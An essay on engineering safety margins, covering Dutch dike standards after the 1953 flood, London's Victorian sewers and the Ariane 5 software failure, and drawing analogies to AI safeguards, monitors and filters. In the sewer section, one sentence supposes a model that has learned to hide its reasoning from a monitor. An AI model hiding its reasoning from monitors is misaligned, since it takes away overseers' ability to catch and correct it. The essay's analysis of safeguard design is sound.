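On the night of January 31, 1953, a north-westerly gale drove the North Sea against the south-western Netherlands. The government engineer Wemelsfelder reported in *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood* that the water rose 50 to 70 cm above the dikes' design levels. It poured over the tops and washed away the inner slopes. Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works* counts 96 large breaches and nearly 400 small ones. The flood drowned 1,836 people in the Netherlands and caused an economic loss of about 10% of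 the country's yearly output.

According to *The 1953 Great Flood*, a chapter in a book on risk, Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes about half a metre higher than the highest flood on record. In 1953 the water rose 50 to 70 cm above that record, enough to use up the margin. It could have risen further, because the wind raised the water at Rotterdam the most, by up to 3.7 metres, near low tide. At high tide the wind added only 3.0 metres.

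### From the highest flood to a yearly probability

A record flood shows only what has happened since people began measuring, which for storm surges in the Netherlands was 1864. In 1939 Wemelsfelder had tried something better. He plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, exceeded each height, and on a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line. The line had no upper end, so no dike could be completely safe. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, gives a version that he and his colleagues revised after the flood:

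height in metres = 2.03 − 0.75 × log₁₀(yearly probability)

A flood 75 cm higher is ten times rarer. On the line relating flood height to frequency, the once-in-100-years flood is 3.53 metres and the once-in-10,000-years flood is 5.03 metres. In 1953 the water at Hook of Holland reached 3.85 metres, which corresponds to about once in 270 years on that line.

Engineers had begun to act on this idea before the disaster, and some new dikes were considerably higher. But most of the old ones had not been raised when the storm came.

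The government appointed a Delta Committee within three weeks. The committee eventually chose to protect the most important region, Central Holland, against a water level expected once in 10,000 years, which was 5 metres at Hook of Holland. Van Dantzig had advised about 6 metres and was very disappointed. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) reports that the committee guessed a dike would fail 12.5 times less often than the water exceeded its design level. That guess made the chance of failure 1 in 125,000 a year, the same probability van Dantzig had attached to his 6 metres.

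The public heard little of this. *The 1953 Great Flood* quotes historians who found that the committee agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report. The committee also feared that people would take "once every 125,000 years" to mean they were safe for the next 125,000 years.

### Van Dantzig's rule

Suppose each metre of extra dike costs I. Raising the dike by X metres then costs I × X, plus a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the height. The yearly chance of a flood falls from p to p·exp(−αX), where α describes how quickly floods become rarer with height. If a flood causes a loss V, the expected loss each year is V times that chance. To cover all future years at a discount rate δ, the country would have to set aside the yearly loss divided by δ. At 4%, an expected loss of 1 million guilders a year requires 25 million. Leaving out the fixed amount, the total is:

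total cost = I·X + p·V·exp(−αX) / δ

The total is lowest when the last centimetre saves exactly what it costs:

I = α·p·V·exp(−αX) / δ

Solving for X gives the best height to add:

X = (1/α) × ln(pαV / (δI))

For Central Holland, which includes large parts of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, van Dantzig used deliberately cautious estimates:

- p = 0.0038, or a flood about once in 263 years
- α = 2.6 per metre, so that every 89 cm makes a flood ten times rarer
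- V = 20 billion guilders
- δ = 4% a year
- I = 42 million guilders per metre

The expression in brackets comes to about 118. Its natural logarithm is 4.77, and dividing by 2.6 gives 1.83 metres. The extra height costs 77 million guilders, about as much as one year's expected loss with the old dike. It reduces the expected loss to 0.65 million guilders a year.

Because the loss sits inside a logarithm, a much larger loss justifies only a moderately higher dike:

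| Loss in a flood | Best height to add | Cost of that height | Chance of a flood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion guilders | 0.95 m | 40 million | 1 in 3,100 a year |
| 20 billion guilders | 1.83 m | 77 million | 1 in 31,000 a year |
| 200 billion guilders | 2.72 m | 114 million | 1 in 310,000 a year |

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds the same 89 cm to the dike height, which is ln(10)/α, so even a large error in valuing the loss changes the height fairly little. Van Dantzig had no good way to value human lives, cultural treasures or the shock to society, so he doubled the material loss, which adds 27 cm, and said that the responsible authorities should choose the real factor.

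The rule is more sensitive to errors in α, which comes from the record of past tides. If α were 2.0 instead of 2.6, the best height would rise by 42 cm, as much as it would if the loss tripled.

Building too low is also much worse than building too high. With these numbers, a dike one metre above the best height costs the country about 27 million guilders more in the long run, and a dike one metre below it costs about 159 million more. A planner who is unsure should therefore add some height.

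### How often to raise a dike

After a dike is built, the land sinks, the sea rises, and people put more houses and factories behind it. The simple rule leaves out these changes, so Van Dantzig extended his formula to include them. In the extended version, later heightenings would restore only the height lost to the sea, while the first had to allow for all future growth in wealth. With his most cautious values, this gave a first heightening of about 2.5 metres.

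Eijgenraam, an economist at a Dutch government institute, showed that this was wrong. At the second heightening, the same formula would again add extra height for growth in wealth, so the plan was inconsistent. The formula also fails if wealth grows as fast as the discount rate. That almost happened, since the Dutch economy grew about 3.8% a year over the following 50 years.

In his solution, planners watch the expected yearly loss, which is the chance of a flood times the damage. With van Dantzig's cautious values it grows 4.6% a year: 2.6 percentage points from a relative rise in the sea of 1 cm a year, and 2 from growing wealth. Each project has a large fixed cost, so it pays to raise the dike in big steps with long gaps between them. Two conditions determine the timing and the size:

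- Start when the loss that a heightening would prevent in its first year equals a year's interest on its whole cost.
- Add height until the last centimetre costs as much as it saves, counting the benefit of postponing all later projects.

The gap between projects is then:

years between heightenings = α × heightening / growth rate of expected loss

For Central Holland, Eijgenraam found that the first heightening should have been 236 cm, because the dike was already far too low. After that, builders should add 129 cm every 73 years. The expected loss was 76 million guilders a year in 1953. Under this schedule, it would fall to about 0.17 million after each project and rise to about 4.8 million before the next.

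As wealth grows, the acceptable chance of flooding has to shrink to keep the expected loss within these limits. The highest acceptable chance would fall from 1 in 4,150 a year in 1953 to about 1 in 18,000 a year by the time the dikes are next raised.

V and today's flood risk affect only the first project. The size and spacing of the routine heightenings depend heavily on the fixed cost. If it were a tenth as large, the best plan under the same conditions would be to raise the dike about 65 cm every 37 years. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, a later paper on the same problem, confirms that a regular cycle of this kind is best.

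Van Dantzig's forecasts of wealth and sea level were poor, but the errors largely cancelled out. Wealth grew almost twice as fast as he had assumed, while the sea at Hook of Holland rose at only about a fifth of his cautious rate. With the actual figures, the best first heightening would have been 233 cm, almost the same as he had calculated.

Overbuilding adds little to the cost here too. Eijgenraam considered a case near Rotterdam in which planners expect the water to rise 76 cm in a century but it rises only 22 cm. They would raise the dike by 61 cm when 46 cm would have been best, but the total cost would be only 6% higher, partly because the next project could wait longer.

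### The standards adopted in 2017

Between 1953 and the 2000s, the Dutch population almost doubled and the economy grew fivefold. *Dutch Dikes and Risk hikes*, an evaluation by the government agency PBL, found that the dikes were stronger than ever but that flood risk had increased, because the population and wealth behind the dikes had grown faster than the dikes' strength. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every flood protection standard at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion.

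Eijgenraam and colleagues tested this advice by calculating the best standard for each area. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* found that only three regions needed stricter standards, at a cost of €3.7 billion. Those investments would return at least 5.5% in their first year, compared with an average of about 1% for the rest of the committee's plan. The government accepted the results in 2012 as a basis for new legislation, and the committee's chairman agreed.

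Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, gives results that make it possible to check van Dantzig's simple rule. If the rule is right, the best standard, as one flood in so many years, should be ln(10)/δ times the ratio of flood damage to the cost of making floods ten times rarer. At the government's discount rate of 5.5%, that multiplier is 42. Across 73 stretches of dike, Kind found a multiplier of 38 with the full model. Individual areas vary more:

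| Area | Damage in a flood | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Simple rule | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75 billion | €348 million | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | €71 billion | €850 million | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 8,700 |

Zutphen deserves almost as strict a standard as the area near Rotterdam because its dikes are cheap to raise, even though a flood in Zutphen would do less than a tenth of the damage. A flood in the Betuwe would do as much damage as one near Rotterdam, but the Betuwe's dikes are long and expensive. These results are uncertain. When Kind's central estimate for a standard is 1 in 2,000, the 80% range typically runs from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

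The researchers designed the standard as an early warning. They set it between the flood risk just after a dike is heightened and the highest acceptable risk, just before the next heightening. When a dike drops below the standard, about 20 years remain before it reaches that upper limit, and large projects take 15 to 25 years to plan and build. The standard works on the same idea as an AI company's safety buffer, but it is based on a measured growth rate and lead time.

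Since 1996 the law has required every dike to be tested every six years. *Implementing risk based flood defence standards* (Slomp, 2016) describes plans for an assessment under the new approach from 2017 to 2023. If a dike drops below the standard just after a test, only about 14 of the 20 years remain by the next one. That is slightly too short for a large project, unless inspectors foresee the problem.

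The 2017 standards also correct an older mistake. The previous standards specified a water level that a dike had to withstand, and most people took the chance of exceeding that level for the chance of a flood. Kind reports that the real chance of a flood was on average two to five times higher, largely because engineers had underestimated piping, in which water seeps under a dike and carries away the sand. River dikes designed for a level expected once in 1,250 years often had around a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*. The first Delta Committee had guessed the opposite, that dikes were much safer than their design levels implied. Since 2017 the standards have limited the chance of flooding itself, so they cover piping as well as water flowing over the top.

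### Whether the method works for AI

Van Dantzig's method requires a long record of high-water levels, flood losses that people can price, and water levels that don't depend on the dike's height. These conditions hold only partly for AI capability.

The Dutch had decades of tide measurements, and Eijgenraam notes that the distribution of extreme water levels at Hook of Holland was the same in 2001 as in 1960. METR's record of time horizons begins only in 2019, and even the growth rate is uncertain. A longer record wouldn't fully solve the problem. Extreme water levels follow a fairly steady pattern, so it makes sense to ask how often the water exceeds 5 metres. But the capability of the best models mostly rises, and once it has passed some level it stays there. A developer might do better to log attacks on one filter and use the log to estimate how often attackers of a given skill turn up.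 The log would probably have to start again when those attackers got better AI assistants.

Pricing the loss is difficult but sometimes possible. Answers to a Dutch survey implied a value of about €6 million for preventing one death by flooding, compared with €2.5 million for a death on the road. A company can similarly estimate the cost of an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but it has much less evidence for estimating the cost of a catastrophe. Van Dantzig thought that if enough land flooded, the country might lack the resources to recover, and that nobody could estimate how much land that would take.

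The logarithm would help in sizing an AI safety measure if each equal increase in the measure's strength made failures rarer by the same factor, as each equal increase in a dike's height does for floods. On the Elo scale for AI supervisors, this holds once the supervisor's lead is large, so by van Dantzig's reasoning a tenfold larger loss would justify about 400 more points of lead. But a developer may be unable to get a supervisor 400 points better at any price, while a dike builder can add another 89 cm for 37 million guilders.

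AI fails the third condition most clearly, because people who misuse models adapt to the safeguards. The Dutch now have this problem too, since computers control several of their movable storm barriers. *The 1953 Great Flood* reports that an official review in 2019 urged better protection against cyber attacks. Engineers can't use tide records to estimate how often a hacker will try to keep a barrier open.

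A higher dike can also increase the damage from a flood. Along the lower Rhine, the floodwater can be deeper if a higher dike breaks, and in the area near Rotterdam that Eijgenraam studied, each extra centimetre of height raises the damage by 0.2%. Stronger safeguards might have a larger effect of this kind if a developer responds to them by releasing a more capable model or giving it more freedom.

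Van Dantzig's formula therefore suits monitors for ordinary mistakes better than defences against deliberate misuse. Honest errors by AI agents are frequent enough to count, their damage can often be valued in money, and they aren't aimed at gaps in the monitoring. For misuse, Eijgenraam's cycle is more useful than the formula for height, because developers will have to strengthen their safeguards repeatedly whatever margin they choose. Raising a dike by 129 cm cuts the expected loss about 29-fold, and growth takes 73 years to undo that. If the expected loss from misuse doubled every 6.5 months, as time horizons do, growth would undo a 29-fold improvement in a filter in little more than two and a half years.

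## London's sewers

Raising a dike by a second metre costs about as much as raising it by the first, but widening a pipe increases its capacity faster than its cost. In the 1860s the engineer Joseph Bazalgette built London a system of large sewers that is still in use. His own figures show a much smaller margin of spare capacity than the enormous one that popular histories say he added on instinct and credit for the system's long life. The margin lasted about 35 years.

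### What Bazalgette planned for

In the 1850s London's drains emptied into the Thames at low tide, and the rising tide carried the sewage back through the city. The authorities invited designs for a remedy in 1849 and received 116, but a series of short-lived commissions built nothing large. Work began only in 1859, under a new Metropolitan Board of Works with Joseph Bazalgette as chief engineer. Cholera had killed 10,738 Londoners in 1853–54 (Halliday, 2019, *Sir Joseph Bazalgette, 1819-91*). It killed another 5,596 in the East End in 1866, two years before the pumping station for the low-lying districts north of the river opened. The ten-year delay probably did more harm than any likely error in the size of the pipes would have done.

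The new sewers ran across the old ones, caught their contents and carried them to outfalls well downstream of the city. Bazalgette, in *On the main drainage of London*, a paper he gave to fellow engineers in 1865, sets out the assumptions behind their size:

| Quantity | At the time | What he provided for |
|---|---|---|
| People per square mile | fewer than 30,000 in many districts | 30,000, or 20,000 in outlying districts |
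| Water per person | 20–25 gallons a day | 31¼ gallons a day (5 cubic feet) |
| Sewage | 14 million cubic feet a day | 17¼ million cubic feet a day |
| Sewage and rain together | varied with the weather | 63 million cubic feet a day |

Where a district already had more than 30,000 people per square mile, he used the actual number. He also assumed that half of each day's sewage would arrive within six hours, a more concentrated flow than his assistant had measured.

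Later writers disagree about the total population Bazalgette planned for, and Halliday gives 4 million. Bazalgette's paper states no total, but a flow of 17¼ million cubic feet at 5 cubic feet per person implies 3.45 million people. The same flow would come from about 4.3 million people using 25 gallons each, which may explain some of the higher figures.

The factor of safety for sewage alone was therefore only about 1.2 over the 1865 flow. Most of the system's capacity was for rain. Bazalgette had recorded rainfall for years and found that a quarter of an inch or more fell on about 25 days a year. Since much of that water evaporates or soaks into the ground, he calculated that sewers with room for a quarter of an inch a day would overfill on no more than 12 days a year, and only briefly.

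### The story of the doubled pipes

In the popular version, Bazalgette calculated how wide the sewers had to be, then doubled the figure to allow for the unforeseen. Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super sewer* says he doubled the proposed size of the tunnels to accommodate the city's growth, and History's *Joseph Bazalgette* gives much the same account.

Bazalgette's paper doesn't support it. He wrote that he calculated the sizes from standard hydraulic formulas, and that making the intercepting sewers much larger would not have been "wise, or practicable".

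The size of the southern outfall sewer suggests that Bazalgette did not double the width he calculated. The sewer is 11½ feet wide and falls 2 feet per mile, and he expected it to deliver nearly 20,000 cubic feet a minute in heavy rain. By the formula engineers use today, a brick pipe on that slope would need to be 10 to 11 feet wide to carry that much, depending on how rough the bricks are. Doubling that width would have made the sewer more than 20 feet across.

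He may still have said something like it in a meeting. The story may also have grown out of his allowance for rain, which took up about as much room as the sewage did at its daily peak. In that sense he did double the sewers' capacity, but for rain he had measured, and a pipe can carry twice as much without being nearly twice as wide.

### Why a wider pipe is cheap

When a pipe runs full on a fixed slope, two things improve as it gets wider. Its cross-section grows with the square of the diameter, and the water moves faster because less of it rubs against the wall. Speed rises with the diameter to the power 2/3, so

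flow ∝ diameter² × diameter^(2/3) = diameter^(8/3)

A pipe twice as wide carries about 6.3 times as much. It needs about four times as much digging, and twice as much brickwork if the wall stays the same thickness or four times as much if the wall thickens in proportion. It therefore costs two to four times as much. A pipe only 30% wider carries double the flow and costs 30% to 68% more.

Bazalgette couldn't provide for every storm. Some brought an inch of rain in an hour, a hundred times the rate he had allowed for, and the southern outfall sewer would have had to be more than 50 feet wide to carry that. He accepted that the sewers would sometimes be too small, so he built overflow weirs to spill the excess, by then heavily diluted, into the Thames instead of people's basements.

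For the smaller branches he preferred an egg-shaped section with the narrow end down. In dry weather the small flow of sewage runs deep and fast through the narrow part, which keeps it clean, while the broad upper part stays empty until a storm.

### How many years of growth to build at once

Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, asked how much excess capacity to build into a new pipeline, steel plant or motorway. Economies of scale make it cheaper per unit to build far ahead of demand, but waiting has the advantage that money not spent on unused capacity can earn a return elsewhere.

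Suppose demand grows by the same amount every year, and each time capacity runs out the owner builds enough for another x years. If cost is proportional to capacity to the power a, and the discount rate is r, the cost of all present and future projects is proportional to

xᵃ / (1 − exp(−rx))

The total is lowest when

a = rx / (exp(rx) − 1)

Like van Dantzig's rule for dikes, this calculation gives the point beyond which building more costs more than it saves. Faster growth calls for bigger projects, but it doesn't change how many years each should last.

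For a pipe, the exponent a lies between 3/8, if cost is proportional to the diameter, and 3/4, if it is proportional to the diameter squared. The board planned to repay about £4.1 million over forty years from a local tax that raised £180,262 a year, which implies an interest rate of roughly 3% for Bazalgette's sewers.

| Power a | Years of growth to build at 3% | Years of growth to build at 10% |
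|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 57 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 12.6 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 6.8 |
| 0.75 | 18 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row there are no economies of scale, so the owner should add capacity only as demand arrives.

Manne also let demand vary randomly around its trend, which makes somewhat larger projects worthwhile. If a project fills up early, the owner has to pay for the next one sooner, and loses more than they would gain if it filled up equally late. Suppose demand rises by an average of one unit a year, with a standard deviation of two units a year. With a discount rate of 10% and a = 0.7, this random variation raises the best project size from 6.8 units to 7.9.

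*Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* reaches the opposite conclusion for a company that can't resell its plant. With even moderate uncertainty about demand, the company should build much less than it would if it could undo the investment. The two results differ mainly because the company can gain by forgoing some sales while it waits to see what demand does, whereas a city has to handle all of its sewage. An AI developer is more like the company if it is willing to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. If it will release the model anyway, it is more like the city and needs the larger margin.

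*A Note on the Deterministic Capacity Problem* points out that Manne's case assumes linear growth, while the economist Srinivasan analyzed growth by a constant percentage, which makes every project bigger than the last. If the cost of successive projects rises faster than the discount rate can shrink it, the total has no limit and the formula gives no best size. That would happen with AI if the load grew 3.6x a year, like time horizons, and the cost exponent a were 0.5, because the cost of keeping up would almost double every year.

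### The margin runs out

Ingenia's *London's deepest tunnel and shafts* says Bazalgette built in considerable spare capacity and the system coped remarkably well for a century and a half, though it relied heavily on later expansion. In December 1899 the London County Council, which had taken over the sewers, approved a large extension because population growth was straining them. The council doubled the capacity of the outfall sewers and expected the extension to cost £3.77 million, not much less than the £4.11 million that Halliday (1997), in *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*, gives for the original works.

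Figures from the London County Council (1912) show why the extension was necessary. About 5.3 million people drained into the system in 1911, 55% more than Bazalgette had provided for. The outfalls treated an average of 305 million gallons a day in 1912, including rain. That is about 49 million cubic feet, more than three-quarters of the original daily capacity.

The original margin lasted 34 years from the opening of the southern works in 1865. Manne's formula gives 18 to 57 years at 3%, so Bazalgette's sewers were about the right size, although he had no such formula. Doubling their diameter would have delayed the extension by generations but cost ratepayers two to four times as much.

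The council was more careful about what it built in advance. At Crossness, the southern outfall, it planned an engine-house with room for eight engines but installed only half the machinery at first. It did the same at Falcon Brook in Battersea, where it ordered the remaining pumps in 1912 for about £9,500 (London County Council, 1913). Adding a pump to an empty bay is fairly easy compared with enlarging a building later, which is awkward and expensive.

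Over the 20th century the overflows became routine. Bazalgette had expected 12 a year, and by 2019 there were about 60. Halliday blames a population that had reached 9 million, more frequent storms, and roads and buildings on land that used to absorb rain. According to The Engineer's *Sewage solution*, as little as 2 mm of rain could cause an overflow. The article also says Bazalgette designed the system for 6 mm an hour, but in his paper he allowed for about 6 mm a day, so the margin for rain was always smaller than the article's figure suggests.

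People also became less willing to tolerate overflows. When Bazalgette began, nothing lived in the river, and an occasional spill hardly made it worse. By the 21st century the Thames had fish again, and storms in 2004 and 2011 killed large numbers of them. Suff reports in an article for the environmental institute IEMA that the overflows broke British and European law. The old margin would therefore have become too small even if the load had stayed the same.

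Separate pipes for rain and sewage would solve the problem. Bazalgette rejected them because they would have cost £10 million to £12 million, more than twice the cost of his own system, and required digging up every street. By the 2010s they would have cost about £14 billion and taken 20 years to build. London built another large pipe instead, the Thames Tideway Tunnel. It is 25 km long and 7.2 metres wide, runs mostly beneath the river, and catches the flow from 34 overflow points. It opened in May 2025 and cost about £5 billion.

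A tunnel of that size holds about a million cubic metres. Before it opened, about 39 million tonnes of sewage a year reached the Thames in some 60 overflows, or 650,000 tonnes each. An average overflow would fill about two-thirds of the tunnel, giving a safety factor of roughly 1.5, though the worst storms bring far more.

*London's New Super Sewer* (Giovacchini, 2025) attributes London's choice of a bigger pipe over more sustainable measures spread across the city partly to institutional habit and ways of financing. Habit may have played a part, but a city with a combined sewer system can't easily change to another kind. London could still reduce the load on its sewers by letting more rain soak into the ground, in addition to using the tunnel.

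### AI safety measures that are cheap to oversize

Spare capacity in a sewer does no harm, and enlarging the sewer later means digging up the street. A safety measure is likewise worth oversizing if its spare capacity needs few extra resources, does no harm, and would be hard to add later.

Among AI safety measures, records of what AI agents do probably come closest to London's sewers. Storage costs little, and keeping fuller records doesn't make a model refuse anyone's request. A developer that discovers a new kind of misconduct can search old records for earlier cases, but only if it kept them. Fuller records do need stronger protection for users' privacy.

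Some classifiers also qualify. Linear probes take so little compute that a developer can run many of them on every conversation. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers work rather like an egg-shaped sewer. A stricter filter doesn't qualify, because it blocks more harmless requests.

Human review has few economies of scale. Twice as many reviewers cost about twice as much, or more if experts are scarce, so a is close to 1 and, under the formula, the best choice is to hire reviewers as the work arrives. That works only if the developer can recruit and train them quickly. Long capability tests, which require timing people on the tasks, are similar.

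Extra capacity also helps only with more of the same kind of load. Bazalgette's outfalls released untreated sewage, and wider pipes did not help once London wanted it treated. By 1912 the council was adding chemicals at the outfalls and shipping 2.6 million tons of sludge out to sea each year. Similarly, giving a monitor enough computing power for ten times today's traffic does not make it better at catching a model that has learned to hide its reasoning.

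For changes of that kind, the engine-house at Crossness is a better example than the wide pipe. A developer can leave room for monitors that haven't been invented yet by building its systems so that a future monitor can read a model's internal activity, see everything its agents do and stop them.

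## Ariane 5 and software reused on a faster rocket

The guidance software of Ariane 5, a European rocket, used up its margin about 30 seconds into the first flight, on June 4, 1996, compared with 34 years for London's sewers. The developers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it worked well, without checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimates the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (roughly $370 million) and the delay to the programme at a year.

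### Thirty seconds of flight

Ariane 5 measured its own motion with two identical guidance units, each containing gyroscopes and accelerometers. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer used the active unit's data to steer the rocket by swiveling the engine nozzles.

Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, takes 45 minutes or more and makes sense only while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, engineers let the alignment software run for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode. This let the launch team restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without aligning the units from scratch. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software,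 according to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the Inquiry Board appointed by the European and French space agencies.

The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this number from a 64-bit format, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The times below count from the start of main engine ignition:

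| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 seconds | The guidance units enter flight mode, with alignment still running |
| About 7 seconds | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 seconds | The horizontal bias exceeds the 16-bit limit in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 seconds | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
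| 47 seconds | Alignment would have stopped |

Both guidance units were in working order until their software shut them down. As the active unit shut down, it sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off its boosters.

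### A margin that was large enough for Ariane 4

The developers knew that such conversions could fail. They checked every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them. A programmer can do this by, for example, substituting the largest number that fits instead of letting the conversion fail. The developers left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's processing capacity. According to the Inquiry Board, they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

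The board's figures allow a rough estimate of that margin. Suppose the horizontal bias was proportional to horizontal velocity, and velocity grew steadily. On Ariane 5 the bias reached its limit 30 seconds after lift-off, so it would have been 1.33 times the limit when alignment ended at 40 seconds. On Ariane 4 it would have been a fifth of that, or 0.27 times the limit. The software therefore had a factor of safety of about 3.75 on Ariane 4, much more than an aircraft's 1.5, but only 0.75 on Ariane 5. If velocity grew with the square of time instead, the two factors would be about 2.8 and 0.56.

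On either assumption, one more bit would have doubled the range and saved the flight. Adding a bit may have been difficult because the value went onto a 16-bit data link, according to Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). But the developers could have doubled the range by making each unit of the stored number represent twice as much, with some loss of precision. They could also have switched alignment off at lift-off, which would have freed processing capacity.

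Leaving the variable unprotected was safe on Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds kept its value well below the limit. But the Inquiry Board found that nobody had fully worked out which values the variable could take after lift-off, and it found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check. The developers didn't know how large their margin was on Ariane 4, so they had no figure to compare with Ariane 5's speed.

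They also had little chance to discover the problem later. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The source code did not mention why three variables had been left unprotected, and the volume of other documents hid the decision from outside reviewers.

Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, draws on a later paper by O'Halloran to argue that the developers reused old requirements more than old code. When engineers replaced the mechanical gyroscopes of an earlier Ariane 4 unit with laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software but reproduced the old functions, including the calculation that later failed. The board's best guess was that this calculation had made sense only for mechanical gyroscopes. If so, Ariane 4 hadn't needed it for years either. Ladkin also quotes O'Halloran's partial defence that the developers may not have been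 able to foresee, when they wrote the requirements, that Ariane 5 would have no use for a quick realignment.

A US military satellite mission failed in a similar way in 1999. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes a software filter that engineers had included for the first Milstar satellite. The manufacturer later decided that the satellites didn't need the filter, but left it in for consistency. For the 1999 launch, an engineer entered a wrong constant for the filter, the rocket lost control, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. The programme office had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994, and considered the software mature and stable.

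Bridge builders have had the same trouble. An analysis from the University of Bielefeld (1998) cites the engineer Henry Petroski's finding that bridges often failed when designers extended a proven design, rather than when they first used it, cautiously.

### Why the backup failed too

A backup provides redundancy, which means having a spare in case something breaks, but it doesn't always add margin. A second rope on a lift can provide both, because the two ropes share the weight. On Ariane 5, each of the two guidance units had to convert the same number into 16 bits by itself, so the second unit added no margin.

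Redundancy works well against random breakdowns. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at random, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the flight triggers a design fault that all the units share. The chance of losing them all is then

chance of total failure = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where c is the chance of the shared fault, p is the chance of a random breakdown and n is the number of units. One unit would fail in about 1,100 flights out of a million, two in 101, and three in 100. The second unit prevents nearly all the random failures, and a third has almost nothing left to prevent.

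If the backup had a different design, with its own independent 1 in 10,000 fault, both units would fail in only about one flight in a million. Le Lann argues that designers who can't prove a system free of design faults have to use different designs, because identical units will all fail together however many there are. Easterbrook (2005) says more bluntly in lecture slides that software redundancy doesn't work. That goes too far, but different designs aren't always independent. A second supplier building the backup from the same specification wouldn't have known the Ariane 5 trajectory either and might have made the same assumption.

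The specification made things worse by requiring a unit to shut down after any software error, so an error in a function that no longer mattered also stopped the function that steered the rocket. The Inquiry Board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to a spare is sensible when a component has broken, but when the design is wrong, a unit that keeps sending its best estimate is more useful than one that shuts down.

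AI developers who run two monitors can measure how much protection the second adds by counting the attacks that both miss in a test. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss 1%. If they are copies of one model, or learned from the same examples, the figure could be close to 10%.

### The tests that would have caught it

After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software on a computer with the rocket's actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight. The Inquiry Board identified two main points before the launch when the developers could have run a similar test.

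The supplier could have tested a guidance unit by itself on a turntable while feeding it simulated accelerometer signals. It tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but it didn't simulate the new trajectory, mainly because the specification didn't include it.

The developers also simulated many complete flights at a separate facility, using much of the real equipment. They had planned to include the guidance units, but in 1992 they decided to replace them with software models. They gave several reasons:

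- They considered the units fully qualified by the earlier tests.
- The test signals wouldn't be precise enough to check the navigation software.
- They could simulate breakdowns only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision risky. A less precise test with the real units would have been better, because engineers could have checked the precision separately. Each round of testing was supposed to cover what the previous one couldn't, but the flight simulations relied on the unit tests, which had never reproduced flight conditions.

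The board made 14 recommendations. The most direct was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and more generally to run no software in flight unless the rocket needs it. The board also said that guidance units should keep sending their best data instead of shutting down, and that test facilities should include as much real equipment as possible. It recommended that engineers identify every assumption, stated or not, that the software makes about the values it will receive, put the trajectory in the specification, and give the documents that justify a decision the same attention as the code. Outside reviewers should check that the arguments are right as well as that the checks were done.

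In their joint statement *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA and the French space agency promised to act on all the recommendations. Le Lann reports in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the next two flights ran with alignment switched off after lift-off.

### The dispute over the cause

The board blamed errors in the specification and design of the software. Others disagreed, and *Ariane 5* (Nuseibeh, 1997) collects their explanations. Programmers blamed a badly handled error, designers blamed the shutdown rule, requirements engineers blamed the leftover function, testers blamed the missing tests, and project managers blamed the weak reviews. Nuseibeh adds that these claims came from researchers, and that practitioners were less eager to accept the blame.

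Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argue in *Design by Contract* that the error was reusing software without precisely stating its limits. They would have written the largest permitted value into the code as a condition, so that reviewers could check whether every use of the software met it. They think this would probably have prevented the crash.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that stating the limit in a contract would have prevented the failure. The condition printed in "Put it in the contract" applies to a number that is already an integer, but the failure happened during the conversion to an integer. The condition would also let through large negative values. His more serious objection is that reviewers at the supplier didn't have the Ariane 5 flight profile, so they could have read the limit and still not known that the rocket would exceed it. He thinks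 a test of the whole system would have been more reliable.

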